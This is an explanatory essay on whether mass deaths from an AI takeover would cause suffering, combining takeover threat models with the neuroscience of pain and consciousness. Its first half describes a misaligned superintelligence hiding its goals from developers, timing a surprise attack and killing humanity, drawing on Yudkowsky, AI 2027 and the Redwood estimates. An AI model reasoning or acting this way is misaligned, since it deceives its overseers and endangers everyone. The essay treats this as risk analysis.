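# Whether sudden mass deaths from advanced AI would involve suffering for those killed

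## What the question asks

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think a very advanced AI system could one day kill every human being, and a few of them picture it happening almost at once. Even then, people could suffer, because real deaths take some time, however little, and people may be afraid before the first death or alive to grieve after it. People who discuss this prospect often assume that sudden deaths would be painless, because a truly instantaneous death would leave no time to feel anything. There is also a separate, much older dispute about whether a death that nobody feels harms the person who dies.

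### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers disagree about whether one is near, or even possible. In a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough, according to Alliancy's French article *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider superintelligence "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", according to their opponents' summary in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects people to build AIs far smarter than humans soon, and calls the technology lethally dangerous.

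The danger comes mainly from misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI system as misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. The report's example is an early version of a well-known chatbot, which sent a user unintended threats of blackmail and hacking. Misalignment that is a nuisance in a chatbot could be fatal in a superintelligence because, as MIRI argues, intelligence can in principle serve almost any goal, and greater intelligence need not bring greater concern for people. A system indifferent to humans would have no reason either to hurt them or to spare them pain, so if the deaths were painless, that would probably be a side effect of their speed.

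An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans, whether or not they kill them, though takeover and extinction are often conflated. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that, if misaligned AIs did take over, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, and that the chance of extinction would be around 25%. It describes itself as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. Its definitions are also broad. "Extinction" covers any case in which every human has died within 300 years of the takeover, and "death" includes altering people without their consent so thoroughly that they become, in effect, someone else. Most of the outcomes these figures cover could therefore be very different from instant killing.

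*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could also lose control of events without any AI system gaining it, if AI caused enough disruption. Such disruption might kill a great many people, but with no AI system in control, it is hard to see what would make them die at the same time.

Many researchers doubt that AI will kill everyone by any means. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research institute RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be harder than people think. He and his RAND colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but anyone attempting it would face significant constraints. In the Los Angeles Times opinion column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Vermeer calls the usual forecasts "prophecies"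 because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. Others think the risk is large. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Surveys cover a wider range of AI catastrophes, and none of them measures the probability of an instant killing. In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, which includes outcomes where humans lose all power but stay alive. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Only about a tenth of the invited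 researchers replied. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that an AI catastrophe would kill over a tenth of the world's population within five years, so a disaster that took the full five years would count. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability by 2100 as 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

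The question is whether the victims would suffer if the event happened. People can reason about this in the same way whether they give the event one chance in a million or one chance in two.

### Suffering, dying and death

Suffering is conscious experience that is bad for whoever has it. Pain is the obvious example, but breathlessness, fear and grief also count, and a person can have any of them without bodily pain.

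Suffering here means something a person consciously experiences. An unconscious body may gasp or jerk in ways that look like suffering, and its nerves may still respond to injury, but nobody is suffering if nobody feels anything. Losses that a person never feels are also excluded. A woman who dies in her sleep at thirty may lose fifty years of life without a moment's distress, which might be terrible for her but would not be suffering.

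The definition sets no minimum length or intensity, so a man who stubs his toe suffers, very slightly and briefly, though few people would say so in everyday speech. The broad definition is useful here because it prevents anyone from ruling out suffering in these deaths just by defining the word narrowly. Someone who thinks that two seconds of terror are negligible may be right, but has to explain why so short a time counts for so little.

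Dying is the process that ends in death, and a person may feel it. Death is the permanent end of a person's life. Someone may dread what their last hours will be like but feel calm about no longer existing, or the reverse. When people say that an instant killing would be painless, they are talking about dying, not about whether death itself is bad.

How long a person takes to die is also a poor guide to how long that person can suffer. It helps to mark four moments for each victim:

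- *W*, the moment at which the person learns that death is coming, if that ever happens;
- *H*, the moment at which the first harm reaches the body;
- *U*, the moment at which the person loses consciousness for the last time;
- *D*, the moment of death.

Pain from the injury can occur only between the injury and the loss of consciousness. Fear of the coming death can start when the person becomes aware of the danger, which may be weeks before the injury or some time after it, and can last until they lose consciousness. From then until death they feel nothing, whether that takes a minute or a day. So one person could take an hour to die and suffer for ten seconds of it, while another could die in two minutes and be aware for nearly all of that time. This is a simplification, because consciousness may fade gradually rather than end at a single moment. The gradual fading hardly matters in a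 death that takes hours, but in one that takes a few seconds it could make up much of the time in which suffering is in question.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, imagined everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts quotes the line and takes it to mean that the catastrophe could come "completely without warning". The deaths in this scenario are sudden in three senses. Each person dies quickly, everyone dies at the same time, and nobody sees it coming.

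An event can be quick, shared by many people at once, or unforeseen without being either of the other two. A man who always faints when he gives blood loses consciousness within seconds, but he knew it would happen and nobody else in the room faints with him. Four hundred students sitting a three-hour exam grow tired together, but the tiredness builds slowly and they have known the date for months. A woman wakes with a mild toothache that she had no reason to expect, but it worsens gradually over two days and affects only her.

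A death is *sudden* if little time passes between the first harm to the body (*H*) and the loss of consciousness (*U*). Deaths are *simultaneous* if everyone dies at the same moment (*D*). A death is *unforeseen* if the victim does not learn that it is coming (*W*) before losing consciousness.

Suddenness, lack of warning and simultaneity each protect against a different kind of suffering. A sudden death limits the pain of the injury, but a person can spend weeks dreading it. Unforeseen deaths cause no fear beforehand, though they may still hurt. If everyone dies at the same time, nobody is left to grieve, but eight billion people could feel pain or terror before they die.

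The properties also partly depend on one another. Suppose the deaths are sudden for each victim but spread over three days. The earliest victims may have no warning, but once news of their deaths gets out, the people still alive have reason to expect the same, and most of them will have lost someone. Unless something stops the news from spreading, the deaths can be unforeseen for everyone only if they are nearly simultaneous. How close in time they must be depends on how far apart people are. A ten-second gap between deaths on two continents would probably go unnoticed, but it is long enough for someone to see another person at the same table collapse.

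The claim that "nobody would suffer" is even more demanding because it covers more than eight billion people, some of them asleep and others in aircraft, down mines or on operating tables. If the killing were sudden and unforeseen for 99.9% of them, about eight million people would still die slowly or see it coming. Any survivors would also mourn the dead, and Redwood Research guesses that a takeover is more likely to leave some people alive than to kill everyone.

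### Four questions in one

The claim that nobody would suffer, together with the thought that this would make the deaths harmless or nearly so, divides into four questions.

Whether the victims would feel pain is an empirical question. The answer depends on how long a person stays conscious after the first harm and how long the brain needs to produce conscious pain. Physiologists and doctors have evidence on both from accidents, illness and experiments. But nobody knows how a superintelligence would kill people, and evidence about one kind of injury may not apply to another. Borderline cases also raise the philosophical question of whether a fading or confused state still counts as experience.

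*Would they be afraid or bereaved first?* This question is also empirical, but the evidence comes from psychology and the history of disasters. The answer depends on how much warning people would have and in what order they would die. Warning is a matter of degree. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as the Los Angeles Times reported. A reader who believes him may be frightened now, without knowing when or how the deaths would happen. People could feel this general fear even before an attack that came with no specific warning.

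*Would a painless death still harm the person who dies?* Two people could agree on every fact about a death, including that the victim felt nothing, and still disagree about whether it was bad for her. Epicureans say it was not, because a dead person experiences nothing. Most of their opponents reply that she lost the life she would otherwise have had. Someone who accepts that reply can believe that an instant killing would cause no suffering but would gravely harm every victim.

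*How much would a few seconds of suffering count?* How long the pain lasts, how intense it is and how many people feel it are factual questions, at least in principle, but how to weigh those facts is a value judgment. One person may add up the seconds across the whole population and conclude that the total suffering is enormous. Another may object that no victim feels the total, and that the worst anyone goes through is a few seconds of suffering.

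How much the two philosophical questions matter depends on the empirical answers. If the victims would feel no pain, fear or grief, there is no brief suffering to weigh, and any harm to them must come from death itself. If the dying would take days, the puzzle about a few seconds of suffering hardly arises, because almost everyone agrees that days of pain and terror are very bad. That puzzle matters most if the deaths would be fast but not instantaneous.

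## How sudden the deaths would be

The idea that everyone would die at the same moment comes from an argument about strategy. Yudkowsky developed this argument in written exchanges in 2021, the year before he published the line about everybody falling over dead. He concluded that if a superintelligence wanted control of the world and expected people to resist, it would hide its intentions, wait until it was almost certain to win, and then kill everyone before anybody could react.

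He treats this attack as a lower bound rather than a prediction. If a human can think of a plan that wins so cleanly, he argues, a superintelligence should do at least as well, perhaps in a way nobody has imagined. He wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with such a system looks "at least as deadly as" everyone dropping dead within the same second. An attack that killed everyone over a month would be equally deadly, so a reader could accept this comparison without expecting the deaths to be sudden.

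### The case for a hidden attack

The argument needs five premises:

1. The AI has long-term goals that people could obstruct.
2. It understands this and can hide its goals.
3. Waiting improves its chance of success and costs it little.
4. The safest attack gives people no time to respond.
5. The AI has the means to kill everyone at once, and can manage without people afterwards.

If all five are true, the deaths would be simultaneous and unforeseen, and probably very quick for each person.

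In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gives two reasons why an AI that cared nothing for people would kill them. It could use the matter and energy that keep them alive. And people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Only the worry about rivals gives the AI a reason to hurry. If it just wanted resources, it could kill people slowly, or take the sun's energy and leave the Earth to freeze. A commenter on the post doubts that watching people would be hard, because several superintelligent guards for every human would take a negligible share of the AI's resources.

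An AI may also start hiding its plans later than the argument requires. Yudkowsky himself thought it more likely than not that an AI would see the advantage of taking over before it saw the advantage of concealing the plan, so its developers might be able to watch it plotting for a while. He expected them to explain the signs away, or to train the AI until the signs disappeared and believe they had fixed the problem. A few engineers would then have had a warning, but almost none of the eventual victims would know about it, so they would still not foresee their deaths.

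An AI deciding when to attack would have to weigh a better chance of success against the value it loses by waiting. Let *p* be its chance of success if it attacks now, and *V* the value to it of everything it could gain by winning. The AI should attack when *p* × *V* is highest, so it should keep waiting while *p* grows by a larger proportion than *V* shrinks. Yudkowsky imagines *p* climbing from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%, while *V* falls very slowly as distant galaxies drift out of reach. Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths estimate, as part of a different argument, that a delay of up to a year would probably lose an AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If that is right, an AI should be willing to wait a year to remove a one-in-a-million risk of failure.

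Some AIs would not wait, perhaps because they value next year much less than this one, or because they expect their developers to replace them soon or a rival lab to finish a competing system. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI in a position like this would attack earlier. Its preparations would be less complete, and a rushed attack is more likely to miss people or to begin in some places before others.

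A fast attack protects the AI only if people could do something useful with the extra time a slower one would give them, so strategy does not always favor speed. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes, discusses a well-known takeover scenario in which the AI first gains control of the economy and the armed forces. He argues that by the end, killing people made almost no difference to the AI's prospects, and that killing large numbers of them earlier would have provoked a stronger response. According to a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a fairly weak AI might find that killing most people was the easiest way to win, while people would pose a negligible threat to a very powerful one.

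It is unclear why an AI strong enough to strike everywhere at once would still worry about what people might do in the following hour. Yudkowsky answers that even a tiny risk is worth removing, because people might respond by exploiting something the AI had never observed. Killing everyone within a second would rule that out. This is convincing if the fast method takes no more resources than a slow one, but an AI that has already won has little reason to spend many more resources on speed.

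### Whether an AI could manage without people

AI Impacts concludes that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. Current AI systems need electricity, and people run and repair the power plants. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Only a few companies operate at each stage, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of experienced engineers.

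An AI might learn to do all the work of keeping itself running alone, such as operating a power grid and making chips, but it could not be sure of its skills without practising them. People would notice that practice much more easily than they would notice the AI lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or force skilled workers to keep the system going, but it would need many people in many countries to cooperate, which is harder than winning over a chosen few.

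AI Impacts also considers an AI that does not mind destroying itself. Such an AI may have no long-term goals, and would then have less reason to seize power and kill everyone. But some people kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts does not rule out an AI acting similarly.

One reader objected that the argument exaggerates the obstacles because it never considers how an AI would try to solve them. For example, if chips last five years or more, an AI that could keep the electricity on would have years to learn how to make new ones. Keeping the electricity on is harder, because faults in a power grid need immediate repair, and an AI without capable robots could not make those repairs. The same reader agreed that the AI would need people for at least some time, so the dispute is over how long.

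This dependence on human labor would mainly affect when people died. An AI willing to wait would have a reason to let them live until machines could do their work. After that, the dependence would no longer protect them. The shift to machines would be hard to hide, but people might not see it as a warning if they wanted the robots and had paid for them.

### *AI 2027* and a less tidy attack

That is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, misaligned AI systems gain the trust of companies and governments and direct the building of a huge robot economy. Medicine cures most diseases, poverty ends, and people grow more trusting with each week that passes without treachery. Everyone knows the machines could overpower humanity, and some are still scared, but most think the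 danger has passed.

By mid-2030 the AI no longer needs people and sees them as an obstacle to its expansion. A hidden biological attack kills most of them within hours. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers or on submarines, and robots scan the brains of the dead. This attack is far slower than Yudkowsky's. Most people have no specific warning before the deaths begin, but those who take hours to die may have time to realise what is happening and see others die. Those in bunkers and submarines have even longer.

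In *My response to AI 2027*, the cryptocurrency programmer Vitalik Buterin (2025) thinks the attack is "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. He mainly objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defences about the same. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, so he argues that society should also be much better at detecting and stopping disease by then. If the world's strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, he adds, the second strongest should be able to install sensors and air filters in buildings. He still thinks a biological war waged by AI would be extremely dangerous, but he doubts it would lead to "a clean annihilation" of humanity.

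Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, partly concedes this point. He writes that history is usually messy and that he and his co-authors were under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He can imagine "something more like a messy war" instead of the single clean strike, but he does not think people would win it. By that stage in the scenario, misaligned AIs build nearly everything, including the defences, and they could work on many protective projects but neglect the few that would stop them.

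Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo, thinks this neglect might expose the AIs. Human experts could list promising defences themselves, and would have reason to be suspicious if the AIs had overlooked the best ones. Kokotajlo answers that the experts would probably disagree about what was missing, so the AIs' choices would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

Abram Demski, another commenter, argues that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people could describe, so finding flaws in one plan is little comfort. His argument is relevant to whether the AI would succeed, but it is much weaker evidence of how long the victims would take to die, because a method nobody has thought of could take a second or a year. An AI indifferent to people would choose a method for its reliability, and the most reliable method might not be the quickest.

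Defences that partly worked would save lives, but they could also make the catastrophe longer and more frightening. If filters and early detection protected only some cities, people in those cities would learn of the deaths elsewhere and might expect to be next.

### Routes that take longer

All the attacks described so far involve an AI that means to kill people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers a wider range of omnicides, which it defines as events that kill all or almost all humans. It sorts them into five categories: those nobody intended, and those intended by a state, by another institution such as a company, by a small number of individuals, or by an AI. Every case fits at least one category, and a case that fits several goes in the first that applies. The paper includes an example story for each category.

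In the story where nobody intends to kill, machines gradually take over work and politics until people have little money or influence. Solar panels and other equipment for machines replace farmland because they are more profitable. Food runs short, and in some regions pollution that does not affect the machines poisons people. Some of the hungry turn to violent protest, and the machines kill them. Within a few years after farming ends as an industry, most of the remaining people have died, largely of starvation, after having a long time to see it coming.

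War causes most of the deaths in two of the other stories. In one, rival states let automated weapons decide when to retaliate, and small border violations set off larger and larger counterattacks until almost everyone is dead. In the other, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company turns to biological weapons in desperation. It hopes to bargain with a vaccine but fails, and most people die over the following months.

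The story about a small group of killers comes closest to Yudkowsky's picture. The group rehearses a worldwide attack in a simulation until the plan seems to work, and then carries it out. The first victims might have no warning. But in Critch and Tsimerman's story, people die in "the attacks and ensuing conflicts", so some would live long enough to fight.

Their story about a murderous AI has two separate periods of killing, and only the second may come as a surprise. In the first, AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. People split into those who accept the AIs' rule and those who resist, and a large portion of humanity dies in the world war that follows. The survivors then live pleasantly under the AIs and do not notice when the machines stop needing them. Finally, the AIs begin to use living things, including people, as fuel and building material.

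The table lists these stories with the others. "Quick" refers to the time between the first harm and death, because none of these writers says when a victim would lose consciousness.

| Scenario | When people die | Quick for each victim? | Simultaneous? | Unforeseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hidden attack | Within one to three seconds | Yes | Very nearly | Yes |
| *AI 2027*, darker ending | Most within hours, survivors later | No, for most | Roughly, except for survivors | For most, until the attack begins |
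| Critch and Tsimerman: small group | During attacks and later conflicts | Not stated | No | Perhaps for the first victims |
| Critch and Tsimerman: AI systems | During a war, then in a later extermination | Not stated | No | Not in the war; perhaps at the end |
| Critch and Tsimerman: companies | Most over several months | Not stated | No | No, for most |
| Critch and Tsimerman: states | During a spreading war | Not stated | No | No, for most |
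| Critch and Tsimerman: no intention to kill | Over a few years | No, for most | No | No |

Of the seven scenarios, only Yudkowsky's attack is quick, simultaneous and unforeseen. Critch and Tsimerman chose one story to illustrate each category and did not try to estimate probabilities, so this count does not show how likely a sudden attack is. Someone who thinks a capable AI would behave as Yudkowsky expects could accept all five categories and still believe that the sudden attack is the most likely. But assuming that omnicide must be sudden leaves out most of the ways it could happen.

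People who run AI companies also worry about the slower kind of disaster. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that almost every AI leader its writers had asked in private named the same greatest fear, a deadly pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. They have in mind a human attacker with help from AI, which would not require an AI takeover. Axios calls this danger plausible but not likely.

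A pathogen that spreads unnoticed can still kill people who know they are in danger. People might carry it for some time without knowing, then fall ill at different times, with hospitals, news reports and worried relatives around them. Only the earliest victims' deaths would be unforeseen. Axios also cites a study in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Most disasters of that size would leave nearly everyone alive, many of them bereaved.

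### How many would die, and why

Greenblatt bases his estimates of deaths from a misaligned takeover on three causes, which differ in how suddenly they would kill people.

The largest is industrial growth. An AI with no interest in people could kill them as a by-product of its expansion, for example by boiling the oceans or destroying the living environment. But the AI would give up so little by keeping people alive that even a very slight motive could be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have such a motive, either because it cared a little itself or because someone else would reward it for sparing people. If it did, he gives about a 20% chance that the motive would fail to save them, perhaps because the AI was impatient or was competing with others. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive would save people from industrial growth.

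He then allows for AIs that care more strongly about people or do not want to expand quickly. His final guess is a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Killing people could also help the AI take or keep power. Redwood Research's notes estimate that, if industrial growth has not already caused extinction, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Failed takeover attempts before then could kill more. The remaining cause is an AI that actively wants to kill people. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

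Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. He expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of cases, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to around half of all people. He rounds these figures freely.

The strategic argument for a hidden attack applies to an AI that kills people to secure power. Greenblatt attributes only about a fifth of the chance of extinction to that reason, and more than half to industrial growth. This doesn't imply that extinction would usually be slow, because the reason for a killing does not determine its speed. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people because they obstruct its industrial growth, and most of them die within hours. An AI that wanted land could clear it quickly, or just let the air and water become unlivable. Greenblatt does not estimate how long the deaths would take.

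Soares replied that he and Greenblatt agree on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin humanity's future, but he thinks Greenblatt is too hopeful about survival. If an AI did have some weak preference about humans, Soares expects that it would probably be distorted, and that something other than the people now alive would satisfy it best. He is also sceptical that the AI would keep copies of people to sell to aliens, and notes that most versions of this would involve a step people would ordinarily call death.

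Soares and the critic who wrote the long reply have a separate disagreement, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, that matters more for timing. The critic thinks that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between powerful AIs. An AI fighting an equal might seize resources that people needed because a few days' advantage could decide the war. Soares does not expect drawn-out fights of this kind because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, one system could choose when to act and kill everyone at the same time. In a war between several AIs, people would die as bystanders, at different times and places.

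Another commenter, responding to Greenblatt's estimates, expects either very few deaths or almost complete extinction. They give a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these probabilities are not conditional on a takeover. If one happens, the commenter expects it to kill about 89% of people.

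On this view, intermediate death tolls are so unlikely because defences tend to hold and then collapse. A hospital system keeps deaths low during an epidemic until it is overwhelmed, and an army protects civilians until it loses. The commenter compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. An AI that killed billions would also give the survivors a strong reason to fight it, and it would then have a motive to kill them too.

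The two-peaked forecast makes it unlikely that only half of humanity would survive, but this doesn't mean the deaths would be sudden. The commenter's reasons describe people who know that they are under attack and resist until their armies, hospitals and power supplies fail. The final collapse could be fast, but most of the victims would have had plenty of warning during the struggle before it.

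## Whether a death within seconds can be felt

Yudkowsky's hidden attack would kill everyone within one to three seconds, which is a long time for a nervous system. A pain signal can travel from the foot to the brain in about a tenth of a second, and by the slower estimates the brain takes about another half second to turn it into a conscious feeling. Someone who stays conscious for two seconds after an injury therefore has time to feel it, but an injury that destroys the brain within a few thousandths of a second is too fast to be felt.

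### From the injury to the brain

Pain usually starts in nerve cells called nociceptors. Their endings, in the skin and elsewhere, react to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage the body. The veterinary review *Neuroanatomy of spinal nociception and pain in dogs and cats* explains that these endings convert the damage into an electrical signal. The signal runs along a nerve fibre to the spinal cord, then passes to another nerve cell that carries it to the brain.

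Two kinds of nerve fibre carry pain signals, at very different speeds. A-delta fibres have a thin insulating layer and conduct signals at 12 to 36 metres per second, according to *Omega-Conotoxins as Experimental Tools and Therapeutics in Pain Management*. C fibres are thinner, have no insulation and conduct at only 0.5 to 1.2 metres per second. This is why a person who touches a hot pan feels a sharp prick almost at once and a burning or dull pain a moment later. Physiologists call these sensations first pain and second pain.

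The travel time is the distance divided by the speed. Suppose the route from foot to brain is 1.5 metres long, and take the typical speeds in *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex*, which are about 15 metres per second for the fast fibres and 1 for the slow ones:

- by fast fibres, 1.5 ÷ 15 = 0.1 seconds;
- by slow fibres, 1.5 ÷ 1 = 1.5 seconds.

The wider range of speeds gives roughly 0.04 to 0.13 seconds for the fast signal and 1.3 to 3 seconds for the slow one. These calculations treat the whole route as a single fibre, although a different cell carries the signal onward from the spinal cord. But the leg makes up most of the distance, so the slow signal still takes about a second. Signals from the face travel a much shorter distance.

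Researchers can check the arithmetic by firing a brief laser pulse at the skin and recording the brain's electrical response through the scalp. After a pulse on the back of the hand, a small wave peaks at about 0.16 seconds and a larger one at about 0.2 to 0.35 seconds. A fast signal takes about 0.07 seconds to travel a metre, so other steps, such as heating the nerve endings and passing the signal from cell to cell, must take up more than half of the first 0.16 seconds. Slow fibres produce a later response even over a short distance. *Assessment of C Fibers Evoked Potentials in Healthy Subjects* reports that when the laser was aimed at people's faces, the slow-fibre response came about 0.2 seconds after the fast one.

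None of these waves shows exactly when a person starts to feel pain. The larger wave after a pulse on the hand resembles the brain's response to sudden events that do not hurt, and seems mostly to reflect the brain detecting something important. A person can also flinch before feeling anything, because fast reflexes do not depend on conscious sensation.

### From the brain's response to a conscious feeling

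The best-known estimate of the remaining delay comes from the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who electrically stimulated the part of the brain that handles touch. He found that the stimulation had to last at least half a second before people felt anything, according to *Decoding time from space*, a 2026 review. Yet nobody notices a half-second lag when someone taps them on the arm. Libet proposed that the brain takes half a second to create the experience but dates it back to the moment the signal arrived, which he called backward referral.

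In another experiment, he gave people a weak electrical pulse that they could barely feel, then a burst of pulses to the brain 0.2 to 0.5 seconds later. According to *Postdiction*, the burst could stop them from feeling the first pulse at all. If extra brain activity can cancel a sensation during that interval, destroying the brain presumably would too.

Critics doubt that half a second is typical. Libet used very weak stimuli, and *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* argues that a barely detectable stimulus might need half a second to reach consciousness only because it is so weak. Libet found that stimulating the skin for as little as 0.05 to 0.1 seconds could be enough. *Free will debates* reports that others say backward referral lacks evidence, although Libet later claimed to have proved it. A fatal injury is usually a very strong stimulus, so half a second is more useful as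 a cautious upper estimate than as a prediction.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene instead thinks a person becomes conscious of something when information about it spreads from specialised areas to a network that reaches across much of the brain. In his experiments, many of them on vision, this happens a few tenths of a second after the stimulus.

Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) argue in *Time Slices* that consciousness is not a continuous stream. They think the brain first analyses an event unconsciously and in fine detail, for up to 0.4 seconds, and then makes the whole result conscious at once. On this view, someone shown a line on a screen for 0.05 seconds sees it only afterwards, as a line that lasted a certain time.

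Their main evidence is that people can see images shown in quick succession as a single image. If a green disc replaces a red one quickly enough, people see one yellow disc. In a similar experiment, researchers showed two pairs of slightly misaligned bars, one pair after the other, for 0.06 seconds in total, and people saw a single pair. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head as late as 0.4 seconds after the bars appeared could still change how that pair looked, so the brain cannot have settled what the person would see before then.

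Touch raises a similar puzzle. A person who is tapped quickly on the wrist and then near the elbow feels a series of taps hopping along the arm. The brain could not place a tap halfway up the arm before receiving the taps near the elbow, so the person must have felt the series only after it ended.

Fekete and colleagues, however, think such results are compatible with continuous consciousness, because the brain could keep combining recent signals in a sliding window. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog replied in *Building perception block by block* (2019) that simple sliding windows cannot explain the illusions of motion. Even if Herzog's account is right, it allows a delay of at most 0.4 seconds, and easier processing should finish sooner. Experiments with faint bars on a screen are also a poor guide to how quickly someone would feel a severe burn.

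This dispute doesn't matter much for a very fast death. All these accounts agree that the brain must process a stimulus before a person feels anything, and their estimates of how long this takes differ by only a few tenths of a second.

### Deaths faster than pain

A person can feel pain from an injury only if they stay conscious afterwards (*U* − *H*) for longer than the signal takes to reach the brain and then become conscious. A fast signal from the foot reaches the brain in about 0.1 seconds. If it takes another 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to become conscious, the person must stay conscious for at least 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the injury.

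Below that range, the injury would cause no pain on any of these accounts. Within it, whether the injury would hurt depends on which account is right and where the injury is. Backward referral, Libet's idea that the brain dates an experience earlier than it produced it, would not change this, because a destroyed brain cannot produce the experience.

The loss of the private submersible *Titan* is probably the clearest recent example. Its hull collapsed in June 2023 as it descended to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. According to the BBC, the US Coast Guard found that the collapse exposed them to water pressure of about 4,930 pounds per square inch, more than 300 times normal air pressure, and caused "instantaneous death". The National Transportation Safety Board's final report also found that they died instantly, according to 6abc's *NTSB's final report on implosion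 of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage* (2025).

The findings suggest that the collapse destroyed the five people's brains in much less than a tenth of a second, though the word "instantaneous" gives no figure in milliseconds. If so, they could not have felt it. The crew of the support ship heard a bang two seconds later, according to PTV News' *Probe blames operator for ‘preventable’ Titanic sub disaster*, but sound takes about that long to rise through two miles of seawater, so the delay doesn't show how long the deaths took.

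The finding rules out pain from the implosion, but it does not show whether anyone on board had been afraid beforehand.

A worldwide attack would not necessarily resemble the *Titan* implosion. People who "fall over dead" have bodies intact enough to fall, and a standing adult's head takes more than half a second to reach the ground even in free fall. The phrase suggests that the body stops working, perhaps with the brain still undamaged for a while. Such a death leaves a gap between the first harm and the loss of consciousness, and even three seconds is several times longer than the delays described above.

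### After the heart stops

Doctors know most about that gap from cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood and the brain quickly runs short of oxygen. The neuroscientist Christof Koch (2023), in *Do not go gently into that good night*, writes that the person faints "within seconds" and that the electrical activity measured at the scalp rapidly fades until it is flat. In the usual account, all experience has ended by then, but Koch leaves open whether a dying brain might still briefly experience something.

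A death "within seconds" could take two seconds or ten, and the difference matters. Either is long enough for a person to feel something, though not necessarily pain, because a failing heart may not set off the same nerve signals as a burn. The person might feel faint, breathless or frightened, or might notice very little before losing consciousness.

Brain cells can stay alive for minutes after they stop producing conscious experience. *Neuro-functional modeling of near-death experiences in contexts of altered states of consciousness* describes recordings from inside the brains of dying patients, whose nerve cells fell nearly silent soon after the heart stopped, perhaps to save energy. A wave of electrical breakdown began to spread through the brain only after a delay of up to four or five minutes, and doctors could still have reversed the damage at that stage.

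### Bursts of activity in the dying brain

Some recordings are harder to reconcile with this. *Surge of neurophysiological coherence and connectivity in the dying brain* (Borjigin et al., 2013) reports brain recordings from rats during cardiac arrest. Within the first 30 seconds, before the recordings went flat, there was a burst of gamma waves, fast electrical rhythms that many researchers associate with consciousness. Gamma waves in different parts of the brain also rose and fell together, and some measures were higher than in awake rats.

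If the burst of brain activity was a sign of experience, the rats might have been conscious for longer after their hearts stopped than an observer would have guessed. But Borjigin Lab's *Could a final surge in brain activity after death explain near-death experiences* reports on only nine anaesthetised rats, and rats cannot describe what they felt.

The study became famous as a possible explanation of near-death experiences, the vivid and often peaceful episodes that some people report after nearly dying. Greyson, Kelly and Dunseath (2017) objected that every rat showed the same burst, whereas only 10–20% of people who survive cardiac arrest report such an experience. This is a good reason to doubt that the burst is a near-death experience, but a weaker reason to think the rats felt nothing, because people may have experiences that they later forget or that are nothing like typical near-death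 experiences.

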